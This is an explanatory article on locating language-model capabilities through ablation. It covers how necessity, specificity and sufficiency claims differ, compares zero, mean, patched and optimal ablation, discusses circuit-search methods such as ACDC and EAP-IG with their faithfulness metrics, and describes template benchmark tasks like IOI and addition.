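# Locating a model's capability by ablation on narrow benchmark tasks

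## What does it mean to say that a capability is located in part of a model?

Capability localisation is the search for the parts of a neural network on which a particular ability depends. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In the standard experiment, researchers switch off part of a language model and check whether its score on a test of the ability falls. If the score falls a long way while scores on other tests hold steady, they often conclude that they have found where the ability is located, for example that a handful of components "do arithmetic". That claim can mean at least five different things, and a fall in one test score supports only the weakest of them.

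### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Much ablation work relies on the description of their internal structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

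No layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at each position is a running total, known as the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its value at position $t$ after all $L$ layers is

$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t^{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{l,i,t} + m_{l,t}\Big)$$

where $a_{l,i,t}$ is the output of the $i$-th attention head in layer $l$ and $m_{l,t}$ is the output of that layer's MLP.

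Attention heads move information between positions. Given the prompt "42 + 17 =", the model must predict the answer at the equals sign, where the residual stream initially contains no information about 42 or 17. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Researchers label them by layer and number, so L16H21 is head 21 of layer 16.

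An MLP works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, treat each neuron as a pair of vectors. The better the incoming stream matches the first vector, the more of the second the neuron adds. Neurons are a much finer unit than heads. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* had between 234 and 1,188 heads and whole MLP blocks combined, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

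Every component adds its output to the stream, so an experimenter can remove its contribution by replacing that output with zero or another uninformative value, such as its average over many prompts. This is called ablation. Later components then compute from an altered stream, so their outputs change too. An ablation therefore measures how well the rest of the network performs without the component, which is not quite the same as measuring what the component did.

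### A capability and a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school word problems scored by exact match, and it stands for multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability such as this, unlike a person's height, is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly.

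Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". One of their examples is adding positive two-digit integers. A test item is a pair $(x, y)$, and the model succeeds if its output matches $x + y$. The test is nearly perfect for this narrow capability because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs, and an experimenter could run them all.

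When the same test is used to measure arithmetic as a whole, two problems can arise, both described in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). First, a test may leave out part of the capability. Two-digit sums leave out multiplication, long numbers and word problems. Omissions can matter even within addition, since *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers and much less well for adding four. Second, a test may also measure things unrelated to the capability. To score on "42 + 17 =", a model must recognise the pattern, produce a number and stop, and an ablation that breaks any of these will lower the score without affecting the calculation.

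In an ablation study, the target task is the benchmark task used as a proxy for the capability. Control tasks are tasks on which performance should not drop if the ablated components serve only that capability.

### Five claims of increasing strength

Let C be a set of components and X a capability. "X is located in C" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
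| 1. Removing C lowers the score on one test of X | The score holds up on fresh questions, or falls just as far when equally many similar components, picked at random, go instead |
| 2. C is necessary across tests of X | The model passes some fair test of X without C |
| 3. C is specific to X | Removing C also harms tasks that do not call for X |
| 4. C is sufficient for X | The model fails at X when C is all that remains, or when C's normal activity returns to a corrupted run |
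| 5. C is the only place where X is carried out | Components outside C do part of the work, or could do it instead |

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the best-documented case for heads that "do arithmetic" in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Using 100 problems from GSM8K, they picked out the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal seemed to hurt most, set their outputs to zero, and ran the full tests. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 37.8% on average over repeated runs. On Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, it fell from 85.3% to 25.1%. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, with a spread as large as the effect, and made no measurable difference on Arithmetic.

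Comparison with a random set is worth building into the measure itself. Li and Subramani do this by defining necessity as

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random control removed}) - \text{acc}(C\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

where the control has the same number of components of each type as C. A positive value means that C matters beyond the plain loss of capacity.

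If the study had tested only two-digit sums, a drop much larger than the random control's could mean that the model uses the heads only for sums in that layout, that it uses them whenever it handles numbers, or that it cannot write coherent text without them. Researchers would need other tests to distinguish between these explanations.

Bair and colleagues have some evidence that the heads they found are necessary across tests. Removing heads found with GSM8K lowered performance on Arithmetic, and removing heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points. Only two of the top five heads were the same in both searches, but those two, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the drop in performance. The heads are necessary only in a statistical sense, since the model still solved more than a third of GSM8K without its five heads. Two tests also don't cover all of arithmetic. *From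 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ablation shows necessity under the tested conditions, and that a different part of the network might compensate on other inputs.

Showing that a component is necessary also doesn't show what it does, a limit that *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) includes in its definition of necessity. Here the component's function is partly known. According to earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, L16H21 attends mostly to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second. These heads seem to fetch numbers rather than do arithmetic.

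Removing the five maths heads had a **specific** effect: scores on four general tests of language and knowledge fell by only about 1 point on average. Removing L1H29, one of three heads in the same model that Bair and colleagues call universal, had a much broader effect. Mathematics scores fell by 81 points, more than when the five maths heads were removed together, but coding scores also fell by 63 and general test scores by 38. On GSM8K, the model without L1H29 often repeated a single sentence of its working. An experimenter who tested only arithmetic would have ranked L1H29 as the best arithmetic head in the model.

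The random control gives little protection against this mistake. Only three of the 1,024 heads are universal, so a random draw of five includes one about once in seventy tries. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) raises the concern that ablating any component needed for fluent text will affect a measure that depends on text, and asks for control components of the same kind from the same layer. A similar doubt applies to a "core linguistic region" that earlier researchers identified by zeroing parameters. Zeroing the region caused damage across languages, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the region may be crucial to the model's abilities in general.

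Evidence that a head is specific to one task depends on which control tasks were used. If L16H21 and L15H13 fetch numbers, a good control would be to show the model two numbers and ask it to repeat the first. None of the four general tests does that. If the model failed this control with the heads ablated, the heads would be specific to handling numbers, and the claim about arithmetic would have to be dropped.

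One way to test whether C is **sufficient** for the capability is to ablate everything except C. The other is to corrupt the prompt and then restore C's normal activity. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, use the second method for single facts. They replace "France" with placeholder letters in a question about its capital, restore the activity that the chosen components had on the intact question, and check whether the model answers "Paris" again.

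Bair and colleagues tried the first test in preliminary experiments, and their task-specific heads failed it. The model performed poorly when they removed most of the other heads, and they describe the task-specific heads as "necessary, but not sufficient".

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) got further in *All for One* with the closely related Llama-3-8B. They blocked nearly all exchange of information between positions, leaving two middle layers in which the last position could collect the numbers. The stripped model reproduced 99.5% of the full model's correct answers to sums of three numbers. They then removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers and kept 95.5% accuracy. The five heads that remained included L16H21 and L15H13.

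The researchers then varied the wording of the addition problems. The stripped model matched the full one every time on "The sum of A and B is", but it reproduced only 0.5% of the correct answers on a story about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1% on a line of Python. The full model got nearly all of these right. The surviving parts are therefore sufficient for addition when the prompt directly asks for a sum, but not in the other two forms. If the researchers had tested only direct requests, they could have reported that the subnetwork was sufficient for addition in general.

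Sufficiency also depends on which other parts of the model the experimenter leaves intact. Naganna and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for MLP neurons that matter for arithmetic whether the problem comes in symbols, words or code. For addition and subtraction, a few hundred neurons per layer were enough to bring performance close to that of the full model, and removing them severely reduced performance. But they ablated only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving all attention heads and earlier layers intact, and they limit their claim accordingly.

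The table orders the claims by ambition, but a set of components can meet a later claim while failing an earlier one. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), a set of neurons in BERT, an older language model, was enough to tell machine-written text from human text. Because other neurons carried the same information, replacing the set with its average values lowered detection performance by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, hardly more than replacing random neurons did.

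**The only place.** The fifth claim is that no other part of the model can produce the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when an intervention on some components changes a behaviour, other pathways may be equally capable of producing it, and that ruling them out is a further task. Redundancy can also hide a location altogether. If either of two sets of components can produce the behaviour alone, ablating one set at a time changes nothing, and the search misses both.

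The fifth claim is false for the arithmetic heads. The neurons that Naganna and colleagues found are outside the attention heads, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of MLP neurons produce different digits of a result. On present evidence, the heads bring the numbers to the last position, and neurons in later layers do much of the calculating.

### Which claim each use requires

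How much this matters depends on how someone wants to use the location. Even the first claim is useful to a researcher who wants to understand a model, because it narrows down where to look. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats localisation as a starting point of this kind and leaves explaining the mechanism to finer-grained analysis.

Editing a model requires specificity, because changing shared components affects everything that uses them. Li and Subramani tested six tasks and five models and found that, with one of their two search methods, removing the heads and MLP blocks identified for a task hurt that task only 0.7 points more than removing those identified for another. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the components found only for addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

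Removing hazardous knowledge is even more demanding, because the removal fails if the model can still reach the answer in any way. Elhelo and colleagues found that one fact can depend on different components when the question is asked differently. In a representative test on countries' official languages, ablating the components for one question format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same facts in other formats fell by at most 8%. Someone who tested the removal only with open questions might think the fact was gone when the model could still pick it out of a multiple-choice list.

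Localisation also matters to architecture designers. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) proposes making it a design constraint, arguing that a system is easier to interpret when its functions have definite places. It also matters in practice for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with layers that need less compute and compress the past into a fixed-size state. A designer who removes attention layers because a capability "is located" in the few that remain is relying on the fourth claim, but a drop in score after ablating those few is evidence for the first.

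## How does an ablation study work?

An ablation study compares a model with a damaged version of itself. It usually runs like this:

1. Pick a target task that the intact model can do, and record the model's score on a set of prompts.
2. Run the same prompts again with a chosen component's output replaced. The weights stay the same.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one.
4. Repeat with random components of the same kind, and with control tasks.

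GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the research on circuits, fails the first step for addition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that it got none of the addition problems right in *MIB*, their benchmark for comparing localisation methods, so researchers can't use it to look for addition heads.

The basic measure in step 3 is

$$\text{drop}(C) = \text{acc}(M) - \text{acc}(M_{\setminus C})$$

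where $M$ is the intact model and $M_{\setminus C}$ is the same model with the components $C$ ablated. For the five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the drop on GSM8K was about 41 points. The subtraction is simple, but the result depends on how the researchers score the answers, what they put in place of the missing output, and how they picked $C$.

### Accuracy and logit difference

Accuracy is the number of prompts the model answers correctly, with each answer marked right or wrong. To produce an answer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and normally picks the token with the highest logit. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

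Suppose the logit difference between Paris and Rome is 6, and ablating one head cuts it to 0.5. The model still answers Paris, so accuracy does not change. Ablating a second head that contributes only 0.6 then changes the answer to Rome, and the whole drop in accuracy appears to come from the second head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against discrete measures and recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits. Components add their outputs to the same stream, so their effects on a logit difference mostly add up, but their effects on a probability do not. If only two answers are in play, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the right one from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching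 in Language Models*, add that probability can hide components that work against the right answer, which show up in a logit difference as negative contributions.

The logit difference also has limitations. It requires a short answer and an obvious wrong alternative, and a worked solution to a GSM8K problem has neither. It also ignores every other token. If an ablation makes the model output a comma instead of "Paris", the logit difference stays the same as long as the logit for "Paris" still exceeds the logit for "Rome" by the usual amount.

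### What to put in place of the output

The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the replacement value, as a small made-up model illustrates. Two heads contribute $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the logit difference, the rest of the model contributes −2, and the answer is correct when $h_1 + h_2 - 2$ is positive. The first head always contributes 3. The second contributes 1.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, so the logit difference is either 2.5 or 0.5 and the intact model answers every prompt correctly.

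| Intervention | Logit difference on each half of the prompts | Accuracy | Mean squared change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Replace $h_1$ by zero | −0.5 and −2.5 | 0% | 9 |
| Replace $h_1$ by its average, 3 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| Replace $h_2$ by zero | 1 and 1 | 100% | 1.25 |
| Replace $h_2$ by its average, 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 100% | 1 |

The first head's output is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry any information about the question, and replacing it with its average changes nothing. Yet zeroing it takes accuracy from 100% to 0%, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that this head does the task. The second head is the only part that responds to the prompt, but zeroing it leaves accuracy at 100%. The average logit difference can also miss the second head's effect. It stays at 1.5 after the last intervention in the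 table, because half of the prompts lose what the other half gain. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison, as in the last column, detects the effect.

Both results for the first head are correct. The model needs a 3 from somewhere, but it does not need the head to respond to anything. Zero ablation removes a component's entire contribution, including the part that never varies. It also gives later layers an input that they may never have received before. If a head's output always lies near some large vector, the later layers were trained only on streams that included it, and their behaviour without it is unpredictable. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier researchers that zeroing can break a model even when the ablated components are unimportant.

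Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across those prompts and removes the part that varies. Which part is constant depends on the prompts chosen. In indirect object identification (IOI), a popular test task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. If every prompt in the average has this form, the average still contains any information that a name comes next. An average over ordinary text would lose much of that information. The average can also be an unfamiliar input, because averaging the vectors for many different names may produce a vector that no actual prompt does.

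The third option is to replace the component's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt. This is the basis of activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda describe as three runs of the model. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores every component's output, then runs "The Colosseum is in", and finally reruns the Colosseum prompt with one component's output taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the patched output was enough to restore the original behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, is a form of ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* treats the first direction as a test of sufficiency and the second as a test of necessity, and stresses that they are not interchangeable.

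Patching removes only what differs between the two prompts. In this example both call for a city, so the components that lead the model to name a city keep working normally. The researcher therefore partly defines the task by choosing the pair. If the counterfactual to "42 + 17 =" is "42 + 18 =", patching leaves everything that handles the plus sign in place, whereas using "42 − 17 =" would interfere with it. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual in IOI swaps one of the names for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name.

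The main argument for using a patched value is that the component really outputs it on some prompt. The combination can still be strange, because the later layers receive one component's output for the Colosseum alongside every other component's output for the Eiffel Tower. The patch also brings in information that points to a particular wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this in a model that had to name the sport of a famous athlete from three options. The model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing, when they replaced everything with averages, but 0% of the time when they replaced everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport.

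Some studies instead add random noise to the vectors for the prompt's key words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that this breaks the model's normal workings. In GPT-2 small, one head in the first layer helps with IOI by detecting the repeated name, but under noise it appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention to the first mention of the name largely disappeared. Using noise also affected an influential result about where GPT-2 XL looks up facts. With noise, restoring MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping the subject for a similar one gave a peak between a half and a fifth as high.

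### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component was supplying. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model respond as if it had read a different prompt, or can conflict with the other components and produce a state that never occurred in training. An estimate of the component's importance should include only the effect of deletion.

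Their solution is to use whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this output is from the intact model's. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so substituting it for the component's output deletes as much information as substituting zero or the average. Any extra damage from using zero or the average must therefore come from spoofing.

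We can split the changes in the table above in this way, using the mean squared change as $\mathcal{L}$. The best constant for $h_2$ is its average, 0.5, which gives a change of 1. Zeroing gives 1.25, of which 1 comes from deletion and 0.25 from spoofing. For $h_1$ the best constant is 3, which gives no change, so the entire 9 from zeroing comes from spoofing. In a real network the best constant usually differs from the average because later layers don't respond linearly. Li and Janson find the best constant by gradient descent.

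They tried this on every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as using the average. If their reasoning is right, spoofing accounts for most of the damage the usual methods measure on this task. The methods also ranked the components differently. Rankings from optimal ablation correlated with those from counterfactual patching at 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zeroing.

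An advantage of optimal ablation is that it doesn't need counterfactual prompts. Li and Janson point out that somebody has to design those by hand for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviours. A counterfactual for "The Eiffel Tower is in" is easy to write, but the counterfactual to a request for a summary is much less clear.

However, the method is a poor guide to whether a component can be permanently deleted. It gives $h_1$ an importance of zero, but deleting $h_1$ would ruin the model unless something else supplied the 3. The constant also comes from prompts for the target task, so it can replace any fixed contribution the component makes to that task. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method reduces spoofing without eliminating it, because every possible value may carry information to later layers.

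### Searching for the components

The most direct method is to ablate each component in turn and rank the components by how much performance drops. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and 100 prompts, this takes 102,400 runs even if each answer is a single token. Many studies also examine which edges matter, where an edge is a route by which one component's output reaches another's input. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small alone.

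Testing one component at a time also misses redundant ones, including backup components, which take over when another is missing. Ruling this out completely would require testing every combination, which means $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution*. Instead of testing heads one at a time, Bair and colleagues use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a few large effects from a small number of combined measurements.

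A greedy search tests each removal with the earlier removals still in place. The best-known version, ACDC, starts with the full network and tests each edge in turn. It deletes the edge if this makes the output worse by less than a set tolerance, and otherwise keeps it. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the other is still there, and keeps the second, because the task now depends on it. This is better than missing both, but the resulting map includes only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of the search.

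Greedy search is also slow. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed 3,322 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit in GPT-2 small with ACDC. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, took 66 seconds. EAP estimates the effect of patching every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated rise in the loss is

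$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $x$, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss can simply be the negative of the logit difference. In words, EAP multiplies how far the output would move by how steeply the loss is changing at the starting point.

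EAP works badly where the loss is flat at the starting point and steep further on. Suppose the loss depends on a single activation $a$. It is constant while $a$ is above 1, and rises by one unit for every unit that $a$ falls below 1. On the original prompt $a$ is 3, and on the counterfactual it is 0, so patching raises the loss by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of $(0-3) \times 0 = 0$.

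Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, an approach known as integrated gradients. Their method is called EAP-IG:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors that represent the words of the two prompts, so the model can run on a blend of them. Hanna and colleagues use $K = 5$. If $a$ rises evenly along the path in the example, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first point and zero at the other four, so the average is −0.2 and the estimate is $(0-3) \times (-0.2) = 0.6$. With more steps, the estimate approaches the true value of 1.

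EAP-IG became a standard method, but its results can change with a new sample of prompts from the same task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of this variation to EAP-IG's formula, which gives every point on the path equal weight even if the activation hardly moves there. They instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The resulting circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

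Another family of methods trains a mask that controls how much of each component is kept, until a small set of components preserves the behaviour. In the version by Arora and colleagues, each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components, patches the rest and updates the ranking. Researchers can then cut off the final ranking at any size. Because this method trains on whole sets of components, it can find combinations that scoring components one at a time misses.

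The search method can greatly affect where a capability seems to be. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP, a method that also multiplies activation differences by gradients but computes the gradients under modified rules. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, which was lower than the overlap of 0.56 between the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

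### Circuits and faithfulness

A model can be represented as a graph $G = (N, E)$, where $N$ is the set of its components and $E$ is the set of edges between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define a circuit as a subgraph $C = (N_C, E_C)$ with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. They say researchers usually build a circuit by averaging each edge's importance over all the prompts, ranking the edges, and keeping the smallest top-ranked set that does the task well enough, generally with a faithfulness of 80% or more.

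To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. With patching, each component $v$ in the test run receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit carry the current output, and all the others carry values from the counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

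where $m$ is the score, usually the logit difference, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with the whole network ablated.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3. With everything patched, the model in effect answers the counterfactual prompt, so the original answer has the lower logit and the difference is −1. If the circuit has a difference of 2, its faithfulness is $(2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75\%$. A circuit with a difference of 5 would get 150%, and one with a difference of −2 would get −25%.

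A circuit with 150% faithfulness is as far from the model's behaviour as one with 50%. Faithfulness above 100% usually means that the circuit has left out components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, each calculated across circuits of many sizes. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which measures how well the circuits do the task. The other is the area between that curve and 100%, which measures how far the circuits are from the model's behaviour.

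The distinction matters for reading the benchmark's leaderboard. Arora and colleagues rank first, with an average of 5.6 on the first measure, and the runner-up scores 1.95. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. The top-ranked method is evidently very good at finding components that favour the right answer, but on average the resulting circuits favour it far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second measure, based on how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one.

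### How much the choice of ablation changes the results

Miller and colleagues retested a circuit for IOI that earlier researchers had traced by hand in GPT-2 small. The original test replaced whole components by averages, took account of where in the sentence each component mattered, and gave a faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when ablation used counterfactual values instead of averages, and when it was applied at every position in the sentence. Depending on the combination, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

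The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. The original researchers averaged the logit differences across prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's, without subtracting a baseline. If the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the two prompts' ratios (75% and 200%) is 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues think most such extremes come from the definition rather than from bad circuits, because the ratio becomes very large when the model's own effect is small.

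Changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and evaluated each circuit twice, once with everything outside the circuit set to counterfactual values and once with it set to zero.

| Search method | Faithfulness with counterfactual values | Faithfulness with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
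| EAP-GP, a version with a curved path between the prompts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T, which separates relevant from irrelevant activity without gradients | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit, which trains a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

CD-T moves from fourth place to first, and EAP-GP falls from a three-way tie for first to fifth. This result comes from one task, one model and one random seed, and the requirement to produce a circuit of fixed size puts ACDC at a disadvantage. But Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider set of tasks, where gradient methods that did well with patching did much worse with zeros.

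This is probably partly because the EAP methods ignore the constant part of a component's output. They rank edges by the difference between two prompts, so anything both prompts share doesn't count towards an edge's rank. A component like $h_1$ is therefore left out of the circuit, which does no harm unless its output is set to zero.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its workings are known in advance. The model computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under zeroing, but patching in the value from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge can be left out under patching. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by patching but checked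 the results against the circuit that is correct for zeroing, which made three search methods appear to fall short. All three methods were perfect when checked against the circuit that is correct for patching.

Other studies find that the choice between zeroing and averaging hardly matters. When Bair and colleagues replaced the five maths heads with their averages, GSM8K accuracy fell by 36 points, compared with 41 for zeroing, and the two figures are within each other's margin of error. On bare calculations, accuracy fell by 55 points with averages and 60 with zeroing. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with averages and compared the drops in accuracy with those from zeroing. The correlation was 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of single neurons.

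*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a contrast localiser, which picks units whose activity differs between two kinds of sentence, and then ablated the top 1%, either by setting their activity to zero or by replacing it with its average. In five of the seven models, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. The average activity of units in those models was close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Many circuit studies use GPT-2, so the literature may exaggerate how much the choice of replacement matters in newer models.

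That can't be the full explanation, because Seth and colleagues also found large gaps in newer models. EAP-IG circuits for IOI in Gemma-2-2B had a faithfulness of 1.00 with patching and 0.24 with zeros, though in Phi-2 both figures were close to 1. A more important difference may be how much of the network the researchers ablate. The studies that report close agreement ablate a limited set of components and leave the rest running. Faithfulness tests keep the circuit and replace everything else, which is usually most of the network, so small errors in the replacement values have many more chances to add up. If so, the choice of ablation matters more for claims that a set of components is sufficient than for claims that it is necessary.

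Sufficiency tests that zero everything outside a circuit can also overstate how much the model depends on that circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, examined a set of heads in a Llama model with three billion parameters. With all other heads zeroed, the model kept about 70% of its accuracy, but zeroing only the set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The study's explanation is that other heads could do the same work, or that zeroing those other heads had removed interference.

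## Which benchmark tasks are used as targets, and why?

Some researchers build their target tasks from a template, filling slots in a sentence with different words and asking the model for the next word. Others use a published benchmark such as GSM8K, mostly unchanged. Template tasks suit circuit-finding methods very well, while published benchmarks are closer to what people usually mean by a capability, but much of what current models do fits neither kind of task.

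### Template tasks

These are typical items from five common template tasks:

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation | Possible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Change the second "John" to "Bob" |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key on the cabinet |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from 1732 to 17 | Any number from 33 to 99 | The war lasted from 1701 to 17 |
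| Addition | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 | The sum of 42 and 29 is: |
| Entity binding | The key is in box D, the coin is in box C. Box D contains the | key | Ask about box C |

The greater-than task has many right answers, so researchers add up the probabilities of all the later years and subtract those of the earlier ones. BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests from 2020, has 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

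Templates are useful mainly because they make counterfactual prompts easy to write. Patching swaps outputs position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same places. With a template, the writer only has to choose filler words with the same number of tokens. Mueller and colleagues checked that every first name in their IOI data was a single token in all the models they tested.

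A researcher can also read the answer from a single prediction, so each of the thousands of runs in a search takes little compute. Some studies restrict a task to make this possible. Rai and colleagues use only sums whose numbers and result are each a single token, such as "10 + 50 =". Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compare circuits for ten tasks, one of which is to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words. The full answer is "two times one plus three", but they score only "two" in their main experiments.

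Researchers can generate as many examples as they need from templates. Mueller and colleagues made 40,000 IOI prompts from 43 sentence patterns, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and about 75,000 arithmetic prompts by listing every pair of one- and two-digit numbers. The prompts are less varied than these totals suggest, since every IOI prompt follows one of the 43 patterns, and a circuit found with one wording often fails on another.

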